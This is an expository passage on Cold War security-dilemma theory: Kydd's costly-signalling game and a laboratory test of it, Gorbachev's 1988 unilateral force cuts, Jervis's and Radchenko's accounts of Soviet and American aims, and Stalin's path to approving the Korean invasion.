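This effect is small, and the experiment changed more than the feeling of power. The powerful group also read that a strike on the neighbor's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success, while the weak group read that it had a 5 percent chance. One of Pomeroy's measures of intuitive thinking was whether participants preferred risky military action now to possible losses later. Someone thinking carefully might well prefer to act at 90 percent and refuse at 5 percent, so this preference is not clear evidence of intuitive thinking.

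Pomeroy found a similar pattern in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. He scored how strongly they felt that Russia's power had grown, and each additional point was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat. This held after he accounted for membership in the ruling party, but it may reflect trust in official accounts of both Russia's success and its enemies.

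If Pomeroy is right, a state that builds up its forces to feel safer may become more alarmed, which could feed a spiral even before its rival responds. But his study measures how threatened officials felt and has no independent measure of how dangerous the Soviet Union was. His findings are therefore a reason to distrust the fears of powerful governments, but they don't show that American fears of the Soviet Union were exaggerated.

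## Can a state prove that it wants only security?

A state that arms out of fear can look like an aggressor, so it would gain a great deal by proving that it wants only security. It cannot prove this just by saying so, because an expansionist state would say the same.

Talk can fail even when neither state doubts the other's motives. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied two states that are each slightly unsure whether current weapons favor attack or defense. A state that sees a clear advantage for attack is hostile. A state that sees a slight advantage for defense worries that its rival sees a smaller one and will be hostile, so it is hostile too. The same reasoning then applies to a state that sees a slightly larger advantage for defense, and so on, until states are hostile however large an advantage they see. This happens as long as hostility is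 the safer choice for a state that is unsure what its rival will do. In many versions of the game, letting the two states talk first makes no difference.

Acharya and Ramsay considered only statements that a state can make without sacrificing anything. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that an expansionist state would be unwilling to copy, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack. Trying to convince a rival with such signals is called reassurance. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his later book on trust, Kydd worked out when reassurance can succeed.

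### Kydd's two-round game

Two states meet twice. Each time, both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, for example by cutting their armies, or to defect, by keeping their armies and using any advantage this gives them. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | It cooperates, rival defects | It defects, rival cooperates | Both defect |
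|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking state** | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expansionist state** | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

A state that wants only security and an expansionist state lose equally if a rival exploits them. They differ only in that the expansionist state would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it.

Trust, t, is the probability that each state assigns to the other being security-seeking. Suppose first that they meet only once, and that a security-seeking state expects others of its kind to cooperate and expansionist states to defect. Its expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, if it cooperates and t if it defects. It therefore cooperates only if t is at least 1/2. This is the same limit on mistrust as before, but with different payoffs. If t is 1/3, two security-seeking states will both defect and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

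Kydd's solution is to have the two states play an earlier round over a different issue. Each state sees what the other did in that round before the second begins. The first-round stakes, a, are the size of the first round's payoffs relative to the second's, so a = 0.5 means that half as much is at stake in the first round as in the second.

Suppose that security-seeking states treat first-round cooperation as proof of good aims and first-round defection as proof of bad ones. Each kind of state then weighs its options as follows:

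1. A security-seeking state that cooperates can expect a(3t − 1) in the first round. In the second it gets 2 if its rival is also security-seeking, which adds 2t. If it defects in the first round it can expect at, and nothing later, because it has ruined its reputation.
2. An expansionist state that defects at once can expect 2at, and nothing later. If it cooperates to win trust it can expect only a(2t − 1) in the first round, but it can then exploit a trusting rival in the second, which adds 2t.

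When t is below 1/2, the security-seeking state is willing to cooperate as long as a is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). The expansionist state is unwilling to copy it as long as a is at least 2t. Between those limits, the first move reveals which kind of state made it. For t = 1/3, the range runs from 2/3 to 2. The total expected payoffs show what happens inside and outside it:

| First-round stakes, a | Security-seeking: cooperate | Security-seeking: defect | Expansionist: cooperate | Expansionist: defect |
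|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

Security-seeking and expansionist states behave differently only when the stakes are 1. When the stakes are 0.2, an expansionist state does much better by cooperating first and cheating later. Security-seeking states can work this out, so they will not accept cooperation as proof that a rival wants only security. When the stakes are 3, a security-seeking state would rather defect than risk so much on a rival it distrusts, so no state cooperates or learns anything about its rival's motives.

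If t is 1/2 or more, a security-seeking state will risk stakes of any size. But if the stakes are below 2t, expansionist states also cooperate in the first round. Security-seeking states trust them anyway and sometimes get exploited in the second round.

Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", if they choose the right signals. He reasoned that both kinds of state fear exploitation equally, but only the expansionist state gives up a gain by cooperating. The security-seeking state is therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, so there must be some stakes that it will accept and an expansionist state will not.

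### Can governments find the middle range?

The range always exists in the model, but it shrinks quickly as trust (t) falls. At t = 0.1 it is only 0.2 to 0.25, and at t = 0.01 it is 0.02 to about 0.0204. A government that distrusts its rival must therefore start with small stakes and judge their size very precisely, but governments cannot measure trust or stakes nearly this precisely. Suppose t is 0.1 and a government offers a concession it values at 0.22. If an expansionist rival values the same stakes at 0.18, it will copy the concession and cheat later.

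This is close to an objection from offensive realists, who argue that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must act as though the worst were true. They believe suitable stakes rarely or never exist in practice. A state that feels insecure will find any meaningful concession too dangerous. If conditions are safe enough for it to make one, they are also safe enough for an aggressor to behave well and wait for a better opportunity. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem".

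Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, found a similar difficulty in the choice of weapons. Reassurance is hard even in Jervis's doubly stable world, where defense has the advantage and observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Expansionist states there also have reason to buy defensive arms, so buying them proves little, and a state must make large concessions to show its motives. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when observers can tell the two kinds of arms apart and neither offense nor defense has the advantage.

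Kydd's result does refute the claim that reassurance is logically impossible between rational states. It leaves open how often real governments manage it.

### The game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game they paired players at random and told each player their own type and the chance that the other was security-seeking, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times the second-round stakes, which paid each player up to a dollar. Between rounds the players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and said how confident they were.

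The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the stakes rose, expansionist players stopped cooperating sooner than security-seeking players. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes, a, were 0.2, and nearly 85 percent when a was 2. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

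But the signals worked much less well than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of security-seeking players should have cooperated in the second round. With all trust levels combined, the share of these pairs that cooperated peaked at just over 40 percent, at a = 0.6. At the highest trust level, it peaked at 54 percent. At the lowest, 60 to 80 percent of security-seeking pairs still ended in conflict at intermediate stakes, where the model predicts that reassurance will work for at least some of the values tested.

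Excessive suspicion is part of the explanation. Security-seeking players defected in the first round 43.4 percent of the time when cooperating would have been the rational choice, given how the other players were behaving. At high trust and a = 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Some players may have disliked risk, but those who defected were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who had cooperated themselves. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of how rational states must behave, but that it may describe some people's behavior.

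Students playing for a dollar are in a very different position from a cabinet deciding whether to disband an army. Yoder and Haynes argue that this difference strengthens their main finding. If students reason less carefully than officials, the pattern Kydd predicted should be harder to find among students, yet it appeared. By the same logic, officials might reassure each other more often than the students did, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often governments would do so.

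The game was also easier than diplomacy in some ways. The players knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance that a partner was security-seeking, and they could not misread a partner's move. Governments have none of these advantages, but they can keep making concessions for years, while each pair of players had only one chance to build trust before the final round. The experiment is good evidence that people understand costly signals and that many still distrust them, but it cannot show how often states succeed in proving that they want only security.

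### Gorbachev's unilateral cuts

On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces over the next two years "on a unilateral basis", without waiting for the West to do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* compared the cuts with the Soviet totals:

| | Announced cut | Share of Soviet total |
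|---|---|---|
| Troops | 500,000 | About 10% |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 18% |
| Artillery pieces | 8,500 | 27% |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | 18% |

Half of the tanks and 50,000 of the troops to be cut were to come from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev also promised to disband six tank divisions there, withdraw the units trained for assault landings and river crossings, and make the remaining divisions "unambiguously defensive". The six divisions made up more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

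A Soviet leader who hoped to invade Western Europe would have been reluctant to make Gorbachev's cuts, because an invading army most needs tanks and river-crossing units near the border, and the disbanded divisions would be hard to replace. Gorbachev also gave up the chance to trade his cuts for Western ones. Two weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviets would prefer to trade, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published.

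The cuts were risky for Gorbachev at home as well. He planned them with a small circle of advisers and never gave the actual numbers to the full Politburo, the Soviet leadership. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect opposition from the military and advised him to find housing for the officers who would lose their posts. Gorbachev never fully took this advice. The National Security Archive links the resentment that followed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

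There were still reasons to doubt that the cuts proved much. A British minister told Parliament that they would reduce the Soviet-led alliance's advantage over NATO in tanks and artillery only from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard 1988). The remaining advantage made the cuts safer for a security-seeking Soviet Union, but also easier for an expansionist one to accept. And on the day of the speech they were only a promise. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation asked whether the Soviets would destroy the withdrawn tanks or merely move them to the rear.

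The most serious doubt was that the Soviet Union might be cutting its army only to save money. That November, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would ruin his new foreign policy. A government in that position might cut its army whatever its aims, then become aggressive again once its economy recovered. This is the bluff in Kydd's game, where an expansionist state cooperates while the stakes are small compared with what it hopes to gain later.

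The value of the signal therefore depended on how likely an observer thought an expansionist leader was to send it. Two officials could reason soundly and still reach different estimates. Suppose both saw a 30 percent chance that Soviet aims had changed, and both thought a leader with changed aims would make such cuts 80 percent of the time. If the first thought an expansionist leader short of money would make them 50 percent of the time, he should have raised his estimate that Soviet aims had changed to 41 percent. If the second put that figure at 10 percent, she should have raised hers to 77 percent.

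### Who changed their minds, and when

Reagan and Shultz needed little persuading, since they had already changed their view of Soviet aims by mid-1988, partly because Gorbachev had accepted the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But some of what persuaded Reagan was easy for Gorbachev to do. In 1987 Reagan gave him lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. An expansionist leader could have done as much, yet Yarhi-Milo found that Reagan took such responses to his personal requests as important signs of good faith. This fits her finding that leaders respond to vivid personal evidence, and it challenges any theory in which the only acts that persuade are those an expansionist would be unwilling to take.

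The announcement astonished the CIA. One of its senior Soviet analysts, Douglas MacEachin, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that if the analysts had predicted a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy." They had struggled to get others to consider even a cut of 50,000 to 60,000. Such a surprise should have made the agencies question their picture of the Soviet Union. But their earlier estimate had warned that Moscow might present a reorganization of its forces as a unilateral cut, so skeptics already had an explanation.

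President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev that day that he would need "a little time to review the issues". Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought the speech was largely rhetorical. He feared that an early summit would create good feelings that Moscow could use to weaken the West's resolve. In another estimate from the period, some analysts saw a tactical search for "breathing space", after which the Soviet Union might return to its old behavior, while others saw a lasting change in how it defined its interests. Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until December 1989.

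American officials paid more attention once Soviet tanks began to leave Eastern Europe. In October 1989, the National Intelligence Council (1989), which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, reported that about half of the promised units and equipment had left. It judged that the withdrawal was real and would reduce the Soviet forces' ability to fight, but noted that the remaining divisions were getting more artillery and could still mount smaller attacks. According to Yarhi-Milo, American views of the military balance changed only at this stage, almost a year after the speech.

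Former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger was not persuaded even then. Yarhi-Milo suggests several reasons. He had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had, and he may have ignored evidence that contradicted his beliefs. He also treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the best guide to his aims, and in 2002 he still called Gorbachev a committed communist. No cut in tanks could be a costly signal to someone who reasons this way, because a leader could always make the cut without giving up communism.

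### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, the psychologist who criticized American policy early in the Cold War, had proposed a similar way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government that followed it would:

1. announce a series of conciliatory steps in advance and invite its rival to respond in kind;
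2. carry out each step on schedule, even if the rival had not yet responded;
3. keep the early steps small, and keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so that a hostile rival could gain little;
4. take larger steps if the rival reciprocated, and resist firmly if the rival tried to take advantage.

Kydd's game supports Osgood's advice to start small when trust is low. Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe for the state that took them, but in Kydd's game they must also be large enough that an expansionist state would refuse to take them. One very small step is not enough, though a long series might be, because an expansionist state would have to keep giving up gains for years.

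Gorbachev's approach had much in common with Osgood's. Snyder (1988) reported that Gorbachev and his aides considered America innately hostile but believed that restraint and concessions could defuse its aggressiveness. The December cuts were unilateral and came with a deadline. When reporters asked Gorbachev whether he wanted anything in return, he said he hoped that the United States and the Europeans would "also take certain steps", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988). But a cut of half a million troops was far larger than the modest opening steps Osgood had in mind.

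The United States responded more slowly than Osgood would have hoped. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, argues that the Reagan administration tended to accept Soviet concessions without reciprocating and to credit them to its own tough bargaining. A government that believes its toughness produced concessions has no reason to offer any in return, since more toughness should produce more of them. Bush did propose cuts by both sides in May 1989. According to the introduction published with the National Intelligence Council memorandum, he did so partly to take the lead in negotiations after further Soviet proposals had won over public opinion.

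Another scholar, Jason Ralph, thought the Americans held back because they doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his plans, not because they doubted his aims. Collins replied that suspicion of his aims lasted longer in the United States than in Europe. Doubts about a leader's ability and doubts about his aims call for different evidence. Kydd's game treats a state as a single player whose aims stay the same, so it cannot be used to judge the value of a signal when a coup might replace the leader who sent it. The physical cuts offered some protection against that danger. A successor could have withdrawn Gorbachev's promises in a day, but rebuilding the tank divisions would have taken much longer, and the West would probably have noticed.

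## What did the two superpowers want?

The American officials who argued about Gorbachev's cuts were asking whether Soviet aims had changed. Scholars still disagree about what the Soviet Union and the United States had wanted during the previous forty years. In *Psychology and Security*, an essay about his career, Jervis recalled giving "different answers" over the years to the question of whether each side's search for security had driven the Cold War. When he was young, and for many years afterward, he leaned toward an arms buildup and stiff diplomacy over conciliation. He gave his most detailed answer in a 2001 essay on the Cold War, which compared the security dilemma with several other explanations.

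### The rival explanations

According to Jervis, traditionalist historians hold that communist ideology drove the Soviet Union to expand, while the United States was ready to accept reasonable settlements on Germany, arms control and the Third World. They think more conciliation would have been useless and might have invited more Soviet pressure. This is the deterrence model, with the Soviet Union as the expansionist state.

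Revisionists argue that ideology and the needs of business drove the United States to open the world to its companies, and that Moscow could have had good relations with Washington only by accepting American dominance. They cite American hostility toward the British Empire during the Second World War, when Britain was an ally. Records from Soviet archives cannot refute these claims, which are about the United States. But Jervis notes that Soviet behavior also alarmed Canadian and West European leaders, which makes it unlikely that the Americans simply invented the threat.

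Hardly anyone argues that both superpowers were expansionist, although it is logically possible. Jervis suspected that people dislike a story in which neither side is sympathetic.

Other historians attribute the Cold War to mutual insecurity. The leading example for its early years is Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), which judges American leaders by whether their fears were reasonable given what they knew. Leffler showed that the leaders' sense of threat depended at least as much on conditions in Western Europe as on Soviet actions. Until the Korean War, they had little fear of a Soviet invasion but worried that poverty and despair would let communists take power through elections, subversion and unrest. The historian Marc Trachtenberg replied that Leffler had understated the Soviet threat. Jervis added that people may like the mutual insecurity explanation for the wrong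 reason, since it lets them avoid blaming anyone.

Another group of scholars explains the superpowers' behavior by their domestic politics. Some argue that President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to convince Americans that a wartime ally had become an enemy, and that later presidents feared that the frightened public would punish them if they tried to reduce tensions. Others trace Soviet policy to power struggles within the Politburo. If these scholars are right, both models are weakened, because each assumes that a state responds to foreign threats and concessions, which a government absorbed in its own politics may barely notice.

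Finally, some theorists think that any two states so much stronger than the rest would have become rivals. The French thinker Raymond Aron called the superpowers "enemies by position." Jervis objected that the two-power world was partly a result of the hostility, because each side mobilized its resources and rallied its allies after the quarrel had begun. Leaders also didn't see a two-power world at first. American officials considered West European power crucial, and Stalin expected the United States and Britain to fall out.

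### What would have satisfied Stalin?

After the Second World War, Stalin tried to gain influence in northern Iran but backed down in March 1946 when the West resisted. He also demanded territory in eastern Turkey and naval bases on the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean.

Jervis accepted that both moves could have had limited aims. In Iran, Stalin may have wanted only to control oil fields, as the Western powers did. In Turkey, he may have wanted a safer frontier and the tsars' old borders. But success in either country would probably have led to further Soviet gains, and Jervis thought Stalin almost certainly saw this.

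Onur İşçi, a historian who contributed to the 2024 *Book Review Roundtable* by Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, calls Stalin's pressure on Turkey a great blunder that frightened the Turks into joining NATO. Either a frightened leader or an ambitious one could have made this mistake, so it is weak evidence of which kind Stalin was. His retreat from Iran is better evidence, because it suggests he was unwilling to risk much for such gains.

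Even if Stalin mainly wanted security, Jervis could not see how the West could have provided it. He thought Stalin would have felt safe only if the United States had withdrawn from Western Europe and much of the continent had become like Finland, which governed itself but took care not to threaten Moscow. Throughout his life Stalin had treated rivals as mortal threats and killed them, and he had learned from communist doctrine that capitalist states would always be hostile. It is also hard to imagine any American offer persuading him to go without nuclear weapons once the capitalists knew how to build them.

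Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious with the Americans and British if it gave in to intimidation or seemed uncertain. It needed a "policy of tenacity and steadfastness." Bargaining this way fit the deterrence model, but it made the West feel more threatened, as the spiral model would predict.

Jervis's most unusual argument is that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his dictatorship and the Communist Party's control over every part of life. These enemies also gave him a reason to keep Soviet citizens away from Westerners, whose way of life might have made the citizens doubt communism. A friendlier West would therefore have endangered his power at home.

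Neither model describes a ruler like this. Reassurance would remove the tension he depends on and threats would add to it, so neither is likely to make him cooperate. However, the argument applies much better to Stalin than to his successors, who were more hopeful about lasting peace. It may help explain how the Cold War began, but cannot explain why it continued for nearly four decades after Stalin's death.

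### Khrushchev and Kennedy in Vienna

For the later period, Jervis relied heavily on a conversation between Kennedy and Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, which the State Department has published in its official record.

Kennedy complained that Khrushchev objected to attempts to eliminate communism where it existed, but seemed to think it was acceptable to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States. Khrushchev replied that Kennedy had misunderstood. He said the Soviet Union opposed forcing its system on other states and merely predicted, based on what he considered a scientific analysis of society, that communism would triumph. He added that the Spanish Inquisition had burned people, but their ideas had survived.

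Kennedy proposed that the two countries conduct this struggle of ideas without harming each other's vital security interests. Khrushchev asked whether he meant that communism should exist only in countries that were already communist, and said that if so, "conflicts will be inevitable."

Kennedy was asking for something close to a freeze on political change. Khrushchev thought no government could grant one, because he saw revolutions in Africa and Asia as the normal course of history. Kennedy thought such a revolution could be a minority seizing power with Moscow's support.

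Soviet leaders wrote much the same thing to each other, which suggests that Khrushchev wasn't only posturing for an inexperienced president. In January 1967 the Politburo adopted a memorandum by the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He wrote that Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted above all "to preserve the status quo in the world" and also hoped to stop communism from spreading, "which is, of course, impossible."

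Moscow did not start most of the revolutions it supported. Jervis thought the superpowers might have settled these conflicts fairly easily if nobody else had been involved. But local movements kept creating new conflicts, and Soviet leaders felt a duty to help. Many Soviet officials regretted the damage to relations with Washington but welcomed each new ally and each sign that their ideology was correct.

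### Why a defensive America sought gains

The United States was richer and had more allies, so it had good reason to like the world as it was. Jervis believed that until the final years of the Cold War, when victory came into view, American officials would gladly have given up further gains for a high degree of security. But they did not think such a bargain was available.

Their reasoning appears in the National Security Council's *NSC 20/4* (1948), the first official statement of American objectives in the Cold War. Truman approved its conclusions that November. The council believed that Soviet leaders ultimately wanted to dominate the world, partly because those leaders thought the Soviet Union would not be safe until communist influence was dominant everywhere.

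The council was less alarmed about the near future, judging that Moscow was probably not planning any deliberate armed action that would involve the United States. Because the communists had failed to win political control of Western Europe, it thought Soviet policies were "probably motivated in large measure by defensive considerations". The council also evidently understood how a spiral might start, since it warned that war could result from a Soviet misreading of American intentions or an American misjudgment of how Moscow would react.

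The United States nevertheless set ambitious goals. It would try to reduce Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened world peace, and to fundamentally change how Moscow dealt with other countries. Without going to war, it would encourage the Soviet Union to pull back from the countries around its borders, help the Soviet satellites become independent and "place the maximum strain on the Soviet structure of power". In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* confirmed that these objectives were still valid.

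A Soviet official who had read *NSC 20/4* could reasonably have concluded that the United States was expansionist. Moscow regarded the countries of Eastern Europe as a buffer against another invasion, and the Americans planned to help them break away.

Jervis attributed these aims to fear. He called the situation a deep security dilemma because the Americans felt they could be safe only if the Soviet Union became weaker. This conclusion depends on accepting the council's account of its own motives. The document was secret, so the council had little need to impress the public, but officials can deceive themselves. A revisionist could argue that a country that feels safe only if its rival shrinks is expansionist in practice, however it describes its motives.

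### Where the two sides could have settled

Jervis found a more ordinary security dilemma in Europe. By the early 1950s the continent was divided in a way that both superpowers could tolerate. They did not formalize this division until the 1970s, when they reached agreements on Berlin and Europe's borders.

Part of the delay came from Eisenhower's wish to bring American troops home. To make up for their absence, he wanted to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, which Moscow could not accept. Eastern Europeans also did not support the governments Moscow had imposed on them, which added to the delay. Jervis thought the two sides might have stabilized Europe sooner, and with less conflict, if each had understood what the other feared.

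He also thought historians were wrong to treat the division of Germany simply as an offense for which one side must be guilty. The division gave each superpower something to preserve. A united, neutral Germany would probably have wanted its own nuclear weapons. Both superpowers would have courted it, and whichever failed to win it over would have been very worried.

The arms competition fits the spiral model too, at least from the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union had a large army in Eastern Europe and plans to use it offensively, which led the United States to build more nuclear forces and find more ways to use them if the Soviets attacked. Those preparations threatened the Soviet Union. Some American commanders wanted superiority so they could coerce Moscow, but Jervis found that most civilians who sought it wanted insurance in case of war, stronger deterrence or protection from critics at home.

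Yet fear sometimes restrained the superpowers. In the Cuban missile crisis, each was so afraid of war that it pressed the other less hard than it could have.

### Was the Soviet Union expansionist?

Jervis concluded that the root of the conflict was "at best" a clash of social systems, and that the security dilemma made it worse. He based this largely on the Soviet belief that communism would triumph, but this belief does not by itself make a state expansionist, because a state that is certain of winning can wait. Jervis's own definition requires an expansionist state to be willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts, but he found that Soviet leaders would not risk what they already had.

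Soviet leaders sent weapons and money to distant revolutions and accepted the damage to their relations with the United States. This puts them somewhere between a state that wants only security and Nazi Germany, but much closer to the first. The traditionalists are right that Soviet leaders wanted more than safety, though this does not show that they would have fought a major war to get it.

Their belief caused another problem, however much risk they would accept. The two governments could not agree to leave the world as it was if one of them thought change was inevitable and felt obliged to assist it. The American diplomat George Kennan argued that many people in Western governments hated Soviet leaders for what they did, while communists hated Western governments "for what they were, regardless of what they did." Jervis thought this was too generous to the Americans, since they also doubted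 that their own system could survive in a mostly communist world.

### The missing invasion plans

When Jervis wrote in 2001, the Soviet archives had revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. This counts strongly against the idea that Soviet leaders were waiting for a chance to invade, and it seems to favor the spiral model.

But an expansionist state that expects to lose a war may not plan to start one either, so the lack of such plans is much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders wanted only security.

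The missing plans are also weak evidence that American leaders misjudged the early threat. In 1948 the National Security Council estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, but it did not expect them to try. It worried instead about political conquest. To test that fear, a historian would need to know how much Moscow hoped to gain from the communist parties of France and Italy. Jervis thought Stalin had such hopes at first but had largely given them up by the early 1950s.

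### Could better diplomacy have worked?

Jervis saw little reason to believe that even the best diplomacy could have ended the Cold War. He found no sign in the Soviet documents available to him that Moscow would have reciprocated any peace initiative the United States might plausibly have offered. The American record was not much more encouraging, because it suggested that good relations would have required Moscow to accept the status quo throughout the world.

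Jervis did not think a harsher policy would have worked either. In his later view, Soviet leaders would not have quietly accepted American domination while their economy was growing and they still believed in their system. Greater conciliation might have brought a temporary détente.

Franklin Roosevelt had hoped for a compromise in which the countries of Eastern Europe would not threaten the Soviet Union and Moscow would not rule them harshly. Finland later showed that such an arrangement was possible. But Jervis doubted that it could have lasted in countries such as Poland, where the population was deeply hostile to the Soviet Union. Stalin tolerated almost no dissent, and local leaders were too weak to keep Moscow satisfied without coming fully under its control.

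A better opportunity may have come in 1961. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Moscow had overlooked Kennedy's readiness to accept the status quo in Europe. Kennedy was prepared to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which was one of Khrushchev's main concerns. Jervis admitted that it was still unclear why Khrushchev refused to settle.

Diplomacy could therefore have made the Cold War less dangerous without ending it. An earlier settlement in Europe might have spared both sides years of crises over Berlin, even if they had continued to compete in Africa and Asia. Jervis recognized that even complete archives might not show how a government would have responded to an offer it never received.

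### The wish for recognition

In *To Run the World* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko draws on extensive research in Soviet archives. He argues that, besides safety and the spread of communism, Soviet leaders wanted other countries, above all the United States, to recognize the Soviet Union as a great power that deserved its rank. He thinks they were often willing to compromise their security to get this recognition.

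Some of the evidence comes from Soviet leaders' own words and conduct. Before his 1959 visit to Eisenhower, Khrushchev spent weeks dictating memoranda to get his arguments straight. According to Kissinger's notes, Brezhnev told him in 1973 that "you and we are going to run the world." A review in the London Review of Books observes that the White House never took this idea seriously, because it did not regard the Soviet Union as an equal and would not have accepted equality anyway.

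Neither model offers a good response to a rival's desire for status. The spiral model's remedy is to convince the rival that it is safe, but a government can feel safe and still resent its rank. The deterrence model's remedy is to deny the rival any gains, but the rival may see this as more disrespect and feel provoked to prove itself. Threats can even satisfy the desire for status. According to Radchenko, Moscow could gain recognition either as America's partner or as its main adversary, so an American president who called the Soviet Union the greatest danger in the world was also confirming its importance.

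The United States could grant the Soviet Union recognition through a summit or a treaty without giving up territory, and American governments tried to trade this recognition for Soviet restraint. But Soviet leaders also wanted revolutionaries to accept them as the head of world communism. If they became too friendly with Washington, China could accuse them of betraying the revolution. Radchenko thinks the American policy failed because Soviet leaders could not or would not reconcile leading world communism with the recognition they wanted from Washington.

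Other scholars think he underrates ideology. In the roundtable by Pomar and colleagues, Kathryn Stoner asks why Moscow would have supported liberation movements in very poor countries if not to show that communism was a better path. Carol Saivetz points out that Soviet leaders used Marxist language even among themselves. When Polish workers challenged their government in 1980, Brezhnev called the unrest an "offensive against socialism by the class enemy."

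Stoner also argues that the theory cannot explain Gorbachev, who gave up much of the Soviet Union's power abroad. Radchenko replies that Gorbachev wanted recognition too, as a moral leader. This is plausible, and Gorbachev did tell the Politburo how much respect his peace initiatives were winning. But if acquiring clients and giving them up both count as seeking recognition, it is hard to say what Soviet behavior would be evidence against the theory.

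In his reply, Radchenko poses a more serious challenge to both models, arguing that scholars cannot really separate security from ideology. Moscow may have wanted communist neighbors in order to protect the Soviet state, or it may have wanted to protect the Soviet state because it was communist. If he is right, historians may never know which motive came first.

They can still ask whether a Soviet government that felt safer would have behaved differently, which is what a rival needs to know. They can also ask what would have happened without communism. Radchenko notes that Russia still competes for influence in Africa although it no longer has a communist model to promote. This suggests that Moscow and Washington could have become rivals even without a clash of social systems, though it does not show that ideology was unimportant in the Cold War.

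## Which model fits the main Cold War episodes?

Historians can sometimes establish what leaders expected when they made a particular decision, even if they may never agree about what the Soviet Union wanted over forty years. Five episodes between 1950 and 1983 do not all fit the same model. The two models fit different stages of the Korean War.

### Korea, 1950

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, a former Japanese colony, at the 38th parallel. By 1949 each half had its own government, and each talked of conquering the other. The North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, wanted Stalin's permission to attack the South. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) traces Stalin's decision through documents from the Russian presidential archive.

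In March 1949, Stalin refused to support a North Korean attack on the South. He told Kim that the North's army was not strong enough, that American troops were still in the South, and that the United States was likely to interfere if the North broke the agreement on the 38th parallel. Stalin's main concern in Korea was defensive. He expected Japan to rearm one day and threaten the Soviet Far East through the peninsula, so he wanted to keep the North as a buffer.

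When Stalin heard that spring that American troops would soon leave Korea, he wrongly concluded that Washington was freeing the South to invade the North. In fact, American officers were telling the South Koreans that they would lose their American advisers and economic aid if they attacked. Stalin responded cautiously by ordering his officials to dismantle a Soviet naval base and close air force offices in North Korea, partly to show that his intentions were peaceful. He also told Kim not to provoke the South.

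No invasion came, and in January 1950 Stalin changed his mind. He gave Kim his reasons in Moscow that April. The communists had won the Chinese civil war without American intervention, China was now a Soviet ally with troops to spare, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. He also cited information from the United States that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere." Weathersby thinks he probably meant NSC 48, a secret strategy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the area the United States planned to defend. A British spy in Washington could have passed it to him.

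Stalin remained nervous. He warned Kim not to expect Soviet troops and made him get approval from China's leader, Mao Zedong. Days before the attack, he refused to let Soviet personnel sail with the North's landing ships, because their presence might give the Americans a pretext to intervene. Yet on June 21 he approved a change that made intervention more likely. The original plan began with a local clash that would have obscured who had started the war. The new plan was to attack along the whole border, and the attack began four days later. Weathersby considers the change a disastrous misjudgment, because an invasion on that scale was bound to remind Western leaders of Hitler.

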